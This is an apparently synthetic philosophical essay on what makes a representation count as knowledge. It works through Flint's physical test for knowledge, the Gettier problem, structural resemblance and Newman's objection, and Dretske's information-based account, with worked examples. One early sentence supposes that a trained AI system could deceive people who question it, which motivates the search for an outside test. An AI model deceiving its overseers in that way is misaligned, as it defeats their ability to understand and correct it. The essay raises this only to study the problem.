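# What makes a representation knowledge: resemblance, prediction and the guidance of action

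## The question and the cases that test an answer

A representation is a physical thing that is about something else. A map is about an area of land, and on the usual view in cognitive science, a pattern of firing in a brain can be about some feature of the animal's surroundings. Representations often fall short of knowledge. A map can be wrong, a guess can be right by chance, and records can be in a form nobody can use. Philosophers have mostly asked what a person needs, beyond a belief, to know something. We can also start from the physical thing and ask what must be true of some ink, a brain or a trained computer network for it to hold knowledge of the world.

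In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on a web forum for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, the independent researcher Alex Flint gives a very simple form of this second version. Somebody points to a region inside a closed physical system and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this claim means at the level of physics and how you would test it.

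*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), the opening post, describes several systems that might contain knowledge. One is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Another is a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A third is just a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next. In the grid, someone testing for knowledge does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where an agent stops and its environment begins, or which mechanism does the computing.

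Flint asks this question because of a hypothesis that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can exert much control over it. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer working out the square root of two by successive improvement, and a team building a house all settle into a small set of end states despite disturbances, but on Flint's account only the builders do so by accumulating knowledge. A test for knowledge might therefore identify systems with an unusual capacity to shape the future. Flint has AI systems in mind, because training can produce a system whose inner workings its makers barely understand, such as a robot vacuum that has learned how its owners behave. Questioning such a system doesn't help if it is trying to deceive the questioner.

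To serve these aims, a definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions that anything exerting goal-directed influence over the future must meet. It should apply to a region of space without presupposing any structure inside or outside that region, and it may not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. Flint asks only for an account of what a detector would have to detect, not for a practical detector.

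### Four cases

The first case is a ship's chart. A crew sails along a coast and draws the headlands, shoals and harbour mouths as it passes them. Most people would say that the finished chart holds knowledge of the coast and that this knowledge grew as the crew drew. Flint says the same even of a chart that sinks with its ship before anyone has used it.

Most people would count a chemistry textbook as a clear example of stored knowledge. It looks nothing like the reactions it describes and cannot answer questions, but a reader can learn from it how to bring about reactions that its authors never saw.

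Light reflected from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and changes the state of its electrons, so the rock's microscopic state comes to depend on events on Earth, including human activity. Someone who could read that state in full could in principle work out a great deal about the Earth, but hardly anyone would say that the rock has knowledge of it.

The last case is a recorder, a computer that stores raw data from its sensors and does nothing else with them. Compare it with a person who forgets almost every observation but builds models from them and acts on those models. The recorder keeps far more detail about its surroundings. People's judgements are less firm in this case, but they would probably call the recorder's contents data or evidence, and say that knowledge is what somebody might get from them with enough work.

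These judgements rest on intuition, and not everyone shares them. One reader replied to Flint's post that the rock, described down to its quantum states, does know about human affairs, because it contains the information. Another asked how knowledge could ever be absent on that view. The first reader answered that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing connects it with that fact. This is consistent, but it removes most of the reason for asking the question, because someone who wants to know which systems to worry about would still need another word for what the textbook has and the rock lacks. Flint made a similar point in reply, that a machine that has stored videos of people is less of a concern than one that has worked out their psychology, even if the videos contain everything needed to work it out.

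An account of knowledge need not agree with every common verdict, but where it disagrees, its defenders have to explain why the verdict seemed right and what the real difference is between the cases people were trying to keep apart.

### Vehicle, target and content

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical thing that does the representing, such as the inked paper of the chart. The *target* is the part of the world that the vehicle is about, in this case the coast. The *content* is how the vehicle represents the target to be, for instance that a sandbank lies two miles south of the headland. If the sandbank lies somewhere else, the content is false and the chart *misrepresents* the coast.

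Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine cause a third. One mapping treats these states as numerals, and a second maps the numerals to numbers, so that whenever the first two states stand for 2 and 3, the state they cause stands for 5. Only the physical states, not the numbers, have any effect on the machine.

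Egan also lists conditions that a theory of content should meet, and one of them is that misrepresentation must be possible. This is hard to secure, because a state can be wrong only if something determines what would make it right. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain brain state, but that a large rat on a dark night sometimes causes it too. If the state means "cat", the rat has produced an error. If it means "cat, or large rat in the dark", there was no error, and stretching the content in this way could explain away any mistake.

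These terms let us divide Flint's question into three. The first is what makes something a representation. Egan adopts the philosopher William Ramsey's requirement that an answer should not count plainly non-representational things as representations. The rock is the obvious thing to exclude on this ground, and it may fail to hold knowledge simply because it represents nothing.

Another question is what fixes the content of a representation, which Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the "content question". For charts and textbooks the answer seems easy, because people settle what the marks mean. But those people's thoughts cannot get their content in the same way, or the explanation would never end. So at least some representations must have content that no interpreter supplies, and Shea reports no agreed account of how they get it. Flint's tester faces this problem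 in full, because nobody tells the tester what the representations in the closed system mean.

What makes a representation knowledge is a further question. A forger who has never seen the coast might draw it from imagination and happen to get it right. The drawing would be a representation with definite, true content, but most people would still deny that the forger knew where the sandbank was. The recorder raises a different problem. Each stored reading may well correctly represent something, such as the brightness of the light at one point of a sensor, but the recorder seems to lack any content about the things a user would care about.

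### Justified true belief

Philosophers have worked hardest on the knowledge question, and the usual starting point is an analysis with three parts. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, states it as follows, for a person S and a proposition P. S knows that P if and only if:

- P is true;
- S believes that P;
- S is justified in believing that P.

The justification clause is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, this analysis was first spelled out by its twentieth-century critics, and calling it traditional, as philosophers often do, is a convenient fiction.

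Gettier argued that the three conditions are not sufficient. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is also justified in believing the conclusion. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. But he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has no idea how many he has.

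Many philosophers tried to repair the analysis by adding a fourth condition. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, Linda Zagzebski (1994) argued that almost all such repairs must fail, and she gave a recipe for producing counterexamples. If the condition added to true belief makes truth likely without guaranteeing it, a belief can meet the condition in full and still be false through bad luck. The recipe starts with such a case and changes one detail, unconnected with the person's grounds, so that the belief is true after all. In her example, Mary looks into a dim living room and believes that her husband is sitting there. Her eyesight is good and she is as careful as usual, but her belief is false because the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who she has every reason to think is in Australia. If her husband is also sitting in the room, on the other side where she cannot see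 him, her belief is true and as well grounded as before, but she still does not know that he is there.

The recipe does not require a person with a belief. Suppose a careful crew with sound instruments charts a sandbank in the wrong place because of a freak error in one bearing. A storm then moves the sand to exactly the place marked. The chart is now correct and the method was good, but the chart is correct by accident.

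Zagzebski allows some ways out of the problem, each with a drawback. A philosopher can strengthen justification until no false belief could have it, which makes the truth clause redundant. One can loosen the tie between justification and truth so far that luck no longer seems objectionable, and accept Gettier's cases as knowledge. Or one can write the absence of luck into the definition, but then luck must be defined. That is not trivial, because some luck seems harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and is lucky to gain true beliefs by reading it, yet this luck seems unobjectionable. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, also notes that philosophers have begun to ask whether the standard intuitions about Gettier's cases are as well supported as they once assumed.

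### What this offers for an unfamiliar system

Flint found this literature disappointing because much of it seemed to be about the words "know" and "believe" and about sorting the possible positions, and less about knowledge as a thing in the world. It also begins with a subject who has beliefs. Zagzebski's *What is Knowledge?*, for example, treats knowledge as a relation between a conscious subject and a portion of reality. Somebody examining a shipping container or a trained network cannot begin there, because they would first have to know which physical states are beliefs and what their contents are, which is already most of the problem.

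Judged by Flint's own purpose, this complaint about usefulness seems right, but it is too sweeping as a description of the field. Fred Dretske wanted an account on which a frog or a rat could know things, so he proposed replacing justification with the reliable production of true beliefs. Hilary Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural kind to be investigated as scientists investigate other kinds, using intuition only to pick out the first examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both views, but the simple reliabilist definition it gives still contains the clause "S believes that p", so the examiner needs a theory of content before using it.

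An epistemologist can object from the other direction that an accurate representation may not be knowledge. Suppose a second crew surveys the coast after the storm that made the first crew's chart true, and draws an identical chart. Both charts are accurate, and they have the same target and, on any ordinary reading, the same content. Yet only the second crew knows where the sandbank is. Neither a theory of content alone nor a measure of how well each chart now matches the coast can capture this difference, which lies in how the marks came about or in what each crew would have drawn if the sandbank had been elsewhere.

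How much this matters depends on what the account is for. One reader of Flint's post was willing to count a dot placed on a map at random as knowledge if it happened to fall in the right spot, since we could then assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing its history. A ship steering by the lucky chart will also clear the sandbank as safely as one steering by the other chart. But Flint asked about knowledge that accumulates. A process that keeps adding true content about new stretches of coast almost certainly has some dependable connection with the coast, and an account of knowledge has to identify that connection.

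There are several candidates for that connection. On the resemblance account, a vehicle is knowledge when relations among its parts match relations among the parts of its target, as distances on a chart match distances along the shore. On the information account, knowledge depends on how much learning the vehicle's state reduces someone's uncertainty about the target and, in some versions, on how much work it takes to extract the answer. Others hold that a match counts only if the system relies on it, or if natural selection or training shaped the system to have it. On the predictive account, a representation is knowledge when it gives correct expectations about what will happen next. On success accounts, it is knowledge when actions based on it achieve their aims. Flint's last proposal was that knowledge is accumulating when an entity's actions become more closely fitted to its particular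 environment.

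## Resemblance between a representation and the world

The simplest candidate for the connection between a chart and its coast is likeness. The coast has roughly the outline that the crew drew, and the chart's usefulness seems to depend on this. But likeness can mean two quite different things, as O’Brien explains in *How Does Mind Matter?*

In *first-order resemblance*, a representation shares properties with the thing it represents. A portrait can have the colour of the sitter's coat, and a model ship can have the proportions of the real one. O'Brien accepts that this resemblance gives many paintings, sculptures and scale models their content.

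The theory that a representation shares properties with the thing it represents does not work for a computer's memory. Suppose a warehouse robot stores the position of a shelf as the digits 0101 and 0011, meaning five metres east and three metres north of the door. The machine stores these digits as high and low voltages. No voltage is five metres long or east of anything, and the shelf has no such pattern of voltages. The same problem arises for brains. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whom O'Brien quotes, pointed out that a theory based on shared properties would need something red and round in the brain of someone thinking about a red ball.

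*Second-order resemblance* requires only that relations among the vehicles follow the same pattern as relations among the things they stand for. The robot's memory can meet this condition, because a shelf further east gets a larger number. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) imagined a group of people and a sheet of paper with one dot for each person. A line joins two dots whenever those two people know each other. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody knows anyone else, the lines form a ring. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though an ink line looks nothing like an acquaintance between two people.

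### The definition, tried on a metro map

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes over from Shea an exact definition of *structural correspondence*. It involves a set of vehicles with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H among them. A function f assigns one of the things to each vehicle and leaves none of the things out. The two sets correspond if and only if, for every pair of vehicles a and b,

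V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b)).

The condition requires the relation V to hold between two vehicles exactly when the relation H holds between the things they stand for. O'Brien requires a match for only some of the vehicles and some of their relations, because he expects that the matches relevant to representation will usually be incomplete.

A metro line has four stations, Harbour, Market, Museum and Airport, in that order, and a printed map has a dot for each. The function f assigns each dot to the station named beside it. V(a, b) means that a line joins dots a and b with no other dot between them, and H(x, y) means that trains run between stations x and y with no other station between them. On the map, lines directly join Harbour to Market, Market to Museum and Museum to Airport, and trains run directly between the stations in each of these pairs. No line directly joins Harbour to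 Museum, Harbour to Airport or Market to Airport, and no train runs directly between those stations. For all six pairs of dots, V(a, b) holds exactly when H(f(a), f(b)) holds, so the map corresponds to the network.

The printer has spaced the dots 3 centimetres apart in a straight row. The stations also lie in a row, but Harbour, Market and Museum are 1 kilometre apart and the Airport is 12 kilometres beyond the Museum. To test distance, let V mean "at most 3 centimetres apart" and H mean "at most d kilometres apart". H must hold between two stations exactly when V holds between their dots. The Museum and Airport dots are 3 centimetres apart, so d must be at least 12. The Harbour and Museum dots are 6 centimetres apart, but the stations are only 2 kilometres apart, so d must also be less than 2, and no number meets both conditions.

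So the claim that the map corresponds to the metro is incomplete until someone specifies f, V and H. Someone also has to decide what counts as a single thing. Newman's example was the London Underground, with all its passages, halls and tubes. He thought the best way to give its complete structure would be to provide a separate plan of each station and a map showing every station as a single dot. A passenger looking for the stairs needs one of the plans, because the map of dots doesn't show them.

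### Surrogative reasoning

The philosopher Chris Swoyer drew attention to what people can do with a structural correspondence, which he called *surrogative reasoning*. A person works on the model and then carries the conclusion over to the target. A passenger at Harbour runs a finger along the printed line to the Airport, passes two dots on the way, and concludes that the train will pass through two stations. The passenger has examined only paper, but the conclusion is about trains. (The psychologist Kenneth Craik thought that brains do something similar with small-scale models of the world.)

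This works because, by the definition, each move of the finger from one dot to the next has a matching stretch of track, so a chain of moves has a matching chain of stretches. If f also pairs dots and stations one to one, anything true of the dots that depends only on which pairs stand in V is also true of the stations, with H in place of V. People can therefore use a map to answer questions its makers never considered, and to work out routes that nobody has travelled.

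Conclusions that rest on anything else do not carry over. A passenger who infers from the even spacing of the dots that the Airport is a short walk from the Museum will be badly wrong. Counting dots can also give the wrong number of stations if f is not one to one. If the designer drew Market twice, with all its lines each time, every pair of dots would still pass the check, but anyone counting the dots would conclude that there were five stations.

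Mistakes on the map itself cause a deeper problem. Suppose the printer accidentally adds a line between Harbour and Airport. That pair now fails the check, so under the strict definition the map no longer corresponds to the network. It corresponds exactly to a circular line and to Newman's four acquaintances. If correspondence were all that made something a representation, we would have to call this a correct map of some ring, but it is a faulty map of the metro.

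*Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006) responds to this problem by treating content and target as independent. The vehicle's structure determines only what it could represent. Some other mechanism, perhaps a causal link or somebody's intention, determines what it is actually about. The misprinted map has a ring as its content and this metro as its target, and it is false because the two do not fit. This seems right, but it means resemblance alone does not explain how a vehicle comes to be about one thing and not another.

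### Goodman's objections

In the opening pages of *Languages of Art*, Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that representation is resemblance. O'Brien's replies to him rely on a claim that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that representation requires a vehicle, an object and an interpretation, which is the vehicle's effect on whoever uses it. A painting of a duke, for example, represents him to viewers because it makes them think about him.

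Goodman pointed out that every object resembles itself as closely as possible, but objects rarely represent themselves. On O'Brien's view, interpretation explains why. A chart resembles itself perfectly, but it makes a navigator think about the coast rather than the chart itself.

Resemblance is also symmetric. If a painting is like the Duke of Wellington, the Duke is equally like the painting, but only the painting represents anything. O'Brien again appeals to interpretation, since people use the painting to think about the Duke and do not normally do the reverse. But a surveyor who had lost a chart might study the coast to work out where the ink had been. O'Brien seems committed to saying that the coast would then represent the chart, which sounds odd but isn't obviously wrong.

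Resemblance is too common to be enough for one thing to represent another. Cars from the same assembly line are very much alike, as are twins, but one car is not a picture of another and a man does not normally represent his twin. O'Brien agrees with Goodman that no degree of likeness is sufficient for representation. A car does not usually prompt people to think about the next one off the line, although a demonstration model in a showroom may.

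These replies answer Goodman, but they rely heavily on the user and don't explain how the viewer's own thoughts get their content. O'Brien avoids an endless series of interpretations by dropping the inner viewer. On his account, a brain state is interpreted when it changes how the creature is disposed to behave towards the object. He assumes that we can describe such dispositions without mentioning further representations.

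O'Brien also accepts the consequence that a map considered apart from its effects on people does not represent anything. It has only a capacity to produce the right thoughts in a reader. O'Brien would therefore have to say that the chart that sinks before anyone uses it, which Flint counted as holding knowledge, has only an unused capacity. The orbiting rock has this kind of capacity too, for a reader with enough skill, so an account based on capacities would still have to explain why the two cases seem so different.

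Philosophers of science disagree about how much representation depends on resemblance. *Scientific representation*, an article on models in science, distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents. It holds that scientists often, but not always, use similarity or isomorphism (a strict one-to-one correspondence) to represent things, but that neither constitutes representation. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, agrees that representing is an action that requires a user and a context, but holds that it succeeds only if structure also passes from the target to the representing object.

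The chemistry textbook is a good test of Ghins's stronger claim. Its ink looks nothing like a reaction, but O'Brien's definition is broad enough to include it because he allows the relations among vehicles to be inferential as well as spatial or causal. One sentence in the book may follow from two others, just as one chemical fact depends on two others. But a reader has to draw that inference, and must already understand the sentences to do so. The textbook can therefore satisfy the definition only if we count relations that exist because of what readers do.

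### Newman's objection

Goodman argued that resemblance is common. Newman had shown in 1928 that resemblance in abstract structure is guaranteed unless the relations are restricted in some way. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our own perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we may assume that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we cannot know what that respect is.

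According to Newman, if Russell is right, we can say only that some relation among the things in the world gives them a certain structure. This tells us very little, because for any pattern of dots and lines, and any collection with as many objects as the pattern has dots, there is some relation among the objects that matches the pattern.

1. Pair the dots with the objects, one to one. Any pairing will do. Write f(a) for the object that goes with dot a.
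2. Go through the pattern. Whenever a line joins dots a and b, put the pair of objects f(a) and f(b) on a list.
3. Let H be the relation that two objects have exactly when they appear together on the list. This counts as a relation in Russell's own logic, which treats a relation between two things as simply a class of pairs.
4. If a line joins a and b, then H(f(a), f(b)) holds, by step 2. If H(f(a), f(b)) holds, the pair is on the list, and only a line between a and b can have put it there, because no other dots go with those two objects. So a line joins a and b if and only if H(f(a), f(b)).

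Any objects have the structure of the pattern if there are enough of them. For example, the metro map connects Harbour to Market, Market to Museum, and Museum to Airport. If we pair Harbour with a cup on a desk, Market with a key, Museum with a coin and Airport with a spoon, we can define a relation that holds just between cup and key, key and coin, and coin and spoon. The map then corresponds to the things on the desk as exactly as it does to the railway. If there are more objects than dots, we can ignore the extra ones. So when we are told that such a relation exists, we learn only that there are enough objects.

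The construction also works in reverse. We start with an ordinary relation among the coast's features, such as "lies within a mile of", and pair each feature with one pebble in a heap of the same number. We then list the pairs of pebbles whose features lie within a mile of each other. That list defines a relation among the pebbles, and under it the heap corresponds to the coast. Flint's tester is in this position, with no key to the encoding. If any relation is allowed, the tester will find a map of the coast in every rock and every large enough heap.

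Newman considered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between, and he argued that excluding such relations would not help Russell. If we already know one structure that the world has, we can use a drawing of it to name the things in the world, and then use the names to define new relations. In Newman's example, one event is named with the Roman letter a and three others with the Greek letters α, β and γ. To get a relation that holds between a and each of the others but not among those others, we can use "has a name from a different alphabet", which is trivial but not fictitious in his sense.

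Russell's defender would therefore have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought this was hopeless for someone who claims to know only which things the relations connect, since all the candidates for a given structure connect the same things. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which he considered absurd. He concluded that we must have some direct grasp of a relation such as causal closeness between events. If he is right, we know more about the world than its structure, which contradicts the strict form of Russell's view.

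Scholars still argue about the reply Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, contends that the letter as printed in Russell's autobiography is missing a crucial "not". Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell's position, arguing that the charge of triviality does not show that claims about structure are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

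For a theory of maps, the freedom to choose the relation H is more damaging than the freedom to choose which point on the map stands for which station. Suppose somebody draws four dots and tosses a coin for each of the six pairs to decide whether to join them. There are 64 equally likely drawings. If each dot already bears a station's name, and V and H are the relations of direct connection used earlier, exactly one drawing matches the metro. If we may choose afterwards which dot stands for which station, 12 match, or nearly one in five. If we may also choose H, all 64 match.

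The chance that a random drawing matches a given network falls very quickly as the network grows. With 20 stations there are 190 pairs, and the chance is less than one in 10³⁸, even if we may assign the names however we like. If we may choose the relation, however, a match is guaranteed at any size. Newman wrote that the only important statements about structure concern the structure produced by "a given, definite, relation". His objection therefore does not apply to the claim that a map matches the metro in its direct connections.

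### One order, many targets

Even if we allow only relations that exist physically in the vehicle, resemblance leaves countless possible targets. Consider three states of a strip of metal, slightly bent, moderately bent and sharply bent, with "is more bent than" as V. Let sharp stand for 10 degrees, moderate for 15 and slight for 20, with "is colder than" as H. One state is more bent than another exactly when it stands for a colder temperature, so the match is perfect. The strip matches any other three things in a definite order equally well, such as three people ordered by "is taller than", three musical notes by "is higher than" or three days by "is later than". It even matches the same temperatures in reverse, if sharp stands for 20 degrees, slight for 10 and H is "is hotter than".

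O'Brien thinks that this objection, perhaps more than any other, explains why resemblance theories are unpopular. His answer uses an example borrowed from Dretske, a thermostat containing a strip of two metals. The strip bends as the room gets colder, until it closes a switch that starts the furnace. Dretske held that the strip represents the temperature because the makers gave it a job on account of what it indicates. O'Brien says that this conflates two relations. Changes in temperature cause changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature also varies in an orderly way with the temperature.

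O'Brien considers each relation without the other to find out which explains the control of the furnace. If the curvature matched the temperature with no causal link between them, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If temperature affected the strip without changing its shape, for instance by only making it hotter, the thermostat would not work. O'Brien's natural example of the first case is certain northern bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-poor water they need. Magnetic north does not cause water to lose its oxygen, but the magnets still guide the bacteria to the right place because the two directions coincide.

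O'Brien then uses behaviour to select the target. The thermostat turns a furnace on and off in response to the temperature of the air, so its states represent air temperature and not the heights of three people. Once behaviour has selected the target, he says, the pattern of resemblance determines which temperature each curvature represents.

Behaviour does rule out the people, since nothing the thermostat does depends on their heights. It is less clear that behaviour singles out the air in the room. The furnace comes on when the strip is cold, so we could equally say that the device responds to the strip's temperature. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the furnace will stay off in a freezing room. Most people would call this a mistake, but it is a mistake only if the target is the room rather than the strip.

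The pattern also does not settle which temperature each curvature represents. The order of the curvatures fits 10, 15 and 20 degrees and 0, 20 and 30 degrees equally well. Requiring equal changes in curvature to match equal changes in temperature excludes the second set but still allows 15, 20 and 25. The correct values are the temperatures at which the strip actually takes these shapes. O'Brien can reply that he counts this orderly variation of curvature with temperature as resemblance, but we could not discover which shape occurs at which temperature by comparing the two patterns.

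The thermostat may not even rely on the order of its states. A strip that snapped from one shape to another at 18 degrees would also control the furnace at that setting. The full range of curvatures matters only when somebody moves the contact to choose a new setting.

A device with two states easily meets the formal definition of correspondence. Artiga's example is a cell in a cricket's hearing organ that switches on when a bat's ultrasound arrives. If the "on" state has, say, 50 times the firing rate of the "off" state, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise, these two relations match, so a plain detector has a structural correspondence with the world. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether structural representations differ from detectors, which he calls indicators. Shea (2023), in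 *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, suggests another way to describe such cases. He calls a family of representations organised when similar vehicles carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items, and he distinguishes this from structural representation. The thermostat may be organised in this sense without being like a map.

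O'Brien admits that the thermostat is a very simple example and that nobody has yet shown that his solution works for complicated minds. Even if it does, his account no longer rests on resemblance alone, because behaviour must determine the target before the pattern can contribute anything. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) similarly restricts the theory by counting only correspondences that a system can use.

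### What a match can explain

The resemblance account does best with the ship's chart. The crew's conventions, such as north being up and an inch standing for a mile, fix the relations before anyone compares the chart with the coast. Given those conventions, the chart could easily have failed to match, so Newman's objection does not apply. The match also explains how a navigator can plot a safe course that no ship has sailed. The account gives a sense in which knowledge accumulates, since more pairs of marks match the coast under the same conventions as the crew adds headlands and shoals.

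The orbiting rock has no conventions for reading it. If we can choose any relation among its electrons, the rock matches the Earth, but so does any other large enough object. If we allow only physical relations, such as a difference in energy that follows a difference in the light striking the rock, it may really match a few events on Earth. But nothing uses the rock to reason or steer, so it is reasonable to deny that it is a map, even where the match is real.

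The recorder is much harder to exclude. Its makers fixed the encoding in advance, so a larger stored number always means more light at that point on the sensor. The stored numbers match the pattern of light in far more detail than any chart matches a coast, and an engineer could work on them in place of the light. If knowledge were closeness of match, the recorder would hold more of it than the crew's chart or a person who remembers only a few useful generalisations. Anyone who denies that it holds more knowledge has to appeal to something other than the match, such as the work it would take to find a sandbank in a billion brightness readings.

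## Information, and how hard it is to extract

A recorder's stored readings depend on what happens around it, even though a sandbank may be hard to detect from them. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to study communication, gives an exact measure of this dependence. The measure doesn't require a record to resemble the world.

### Three bits about eight places

In one of Flint's examples, a computer in a shipping container searches for an object with its camera and stores the object's position. Suppose there are eight possible places, and somebody sets up the container many times, choosing a place at random each time. If p(x) is the probability that the object is in place x, the *entropy* of its position X is

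H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Each place has a probability of 1/8 and adds 3/8 to the sum, so the entropy is 3 bits. This is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the object, because each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining places.

The *mutual information* between two things is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair. If M is the state of the computer's memory,

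I(X; M) = H(X) + H(M) − H(X, M).

Before the search, the memory is in the same state in every trial, so its entropy is 0. The place and the memory together have an entropy of 3 bits, so their mutual information is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. After the search, the memory has eight equally likely states and an entropy of 3 bits. The pair still has only eight possible states, because each place goes with one state of the memory. The mutual information is now 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, so someone who reads the memory can identify the place without asking any questions.

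Errors sharply reduce mutual information. Suppose the camera fails in half the trials, and the computer then stores one of the eight places at random. The memory is still right 9 times out of 16, but the mutual information drops from 3 bits to about 0.78.

The computer could store the first place as 000, 111 or any other pattern, and the result would still be 3 bits as long as different places get different patterns. Flint's tester could therefore measure the increase without knowing how the computer represents anything. The measure also avoids Newman's objection. We can always invent a relation that makes a heap of pebbles correspond to a coast, but the heap would have been the same if the coast had been different, so their mutual information is zero. A chart that a forger draws from imagination also has no mutual information with the coast, even if it happens to be accurate.

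A single snapshot of a system has no mutual information. The tester has to run or simulate the system many times to find out how its parts vary together. There is only one of any real coast, so someone must decide which other coasts were possible and how likely each was.

The chemistry textbook raises the same problem. If the laws of chemistry are the same in every trial, their entropy is zero, and nothing can have mutual information with them. The same is true of arithmetic. A reader who replied to Flint did not know the product of 384,384 and 20,201 until a calculator gave 7,764,941,184. The product could not have been any other number, so on this measure the calculator provided no information about it. Flint concluded that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, but these cases cast some doubt on whether it is necessary.

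### Belief caused by information

Mutual information is an average over many trials, so it cannot be used to determine what a particular chart or signal conveys. A careful crew's charts may have high mutual information with the coasts they show even if one chart puts a sandbank in the wrong place. Dretske gave an account of individual signals in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

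As Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is so when the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The connection between the signal and what it indicates must also be lawful. A thermometer does not carry information about a distant room that happens to be at the same temperature, because it would have given the same reading if that room had been colder.

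According to Jaeger (2004), Dretske defines knowledge in terms of information. A subject knows that s is F if and only if they believe that s is F and the information that s is F causes or sustains this belief. To explain how information can cause a belief, Dretske gives the example of a friend who has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If this pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have convinced you, and somebody else could have been at the door, you don't know it, because the pattern that carried the information played no part in producing your belief.

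This definition blocks Gettier's cases without appealing to justification, because information cannot be false. In Zagzebski's example, the light from the dimly lit chair could have come from Mary's husband or from his brother, so it does not carry the information that her husband is in the room. She therefore does not know that he is.

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that both were true. Information could also be lost in copying. If a message makes an event 0.91 probable, and a copy makes it 0.91 probable that the message was sent, the event may be less than 0.9 probable given the copy. Any lower threshold also looks arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it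 is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

The main difficulty is that hardly any signal seems to meet this standard. The spring in a gauge can weaken, and people can hallucinate. Dretske replied that we always measure information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he called *channel conditions*. An engineer reading a good voltmeter ignores the possibility that its spring has turned to putty. If every logical possibility counted, no signal would carry information, just as no room would be empty if air molecules counted as things.

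Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that requiring a probability of 1 makes the account apply to an idealised world rather than the real one. Dretske admitted that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This choice matters in the cases he wanted to settle. If we treat it as fixed that the brother is in Australia, Mary's evidence would seem to exclude him, and only the fact that he has come home shows that we were wrong to treat it as fixed. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information*, a 1990 paper in *Synthese*, argues that Dretske's account is inadequate as it stands, and that there seems to be no way to tighten it without bringing back a theory of justification.

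Dretske held that a thing contains information whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. The orbiting rock may therefore contain plenty of information, but on his view it has no knowledge because it has no beliefs. He took beliefs to be internal structures that acquired the role of carrying certain information during learning, and he later developed this idea into an appeal to function. Flint's tester does not know which structures are beliefs, so Flint tried to use information alone.

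### The casing, the rock and the camera

Flint first considered the proposal that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region's mutual information with its surroundings rises. The computer that finds the object passes this test, but so does its metal casing. Light from the object strikes the casing as well as the camera and leaves tiny marks that depend on the object's position, just as light from the Earth marks the orbiting rock. The casing's mutual information with the object may be as high as the memory's, yet nobody would say the casing knows where the object is.

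The second problem concerns self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is learning about itself. But anything's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, since H(X) + H(X) − H(X, X) = H(X). By this measure, both the computer and a rock have complete information about themselves from the start. One reader suggested looking at only part of the computer, which seems right. Across many differently wired machines, the mutual information between the memory and the processor is zero at first and rises as the computer draws the diagram. This change doesn't help with the casing, which is already separate from the object.

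In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint proposed a fix for both problems. A *digital abstraction layer* sorts a system's detailed physical states into groups, so that knowing which group the system is in now lets you predict which group it will be in next. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into "high" and "low". Someone who knows which cells are high and which are low can work out what the computer will do next without knowing where any electron is. DNA is another example, with four groups of atomic arrangements, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T, so each position holds two bits.

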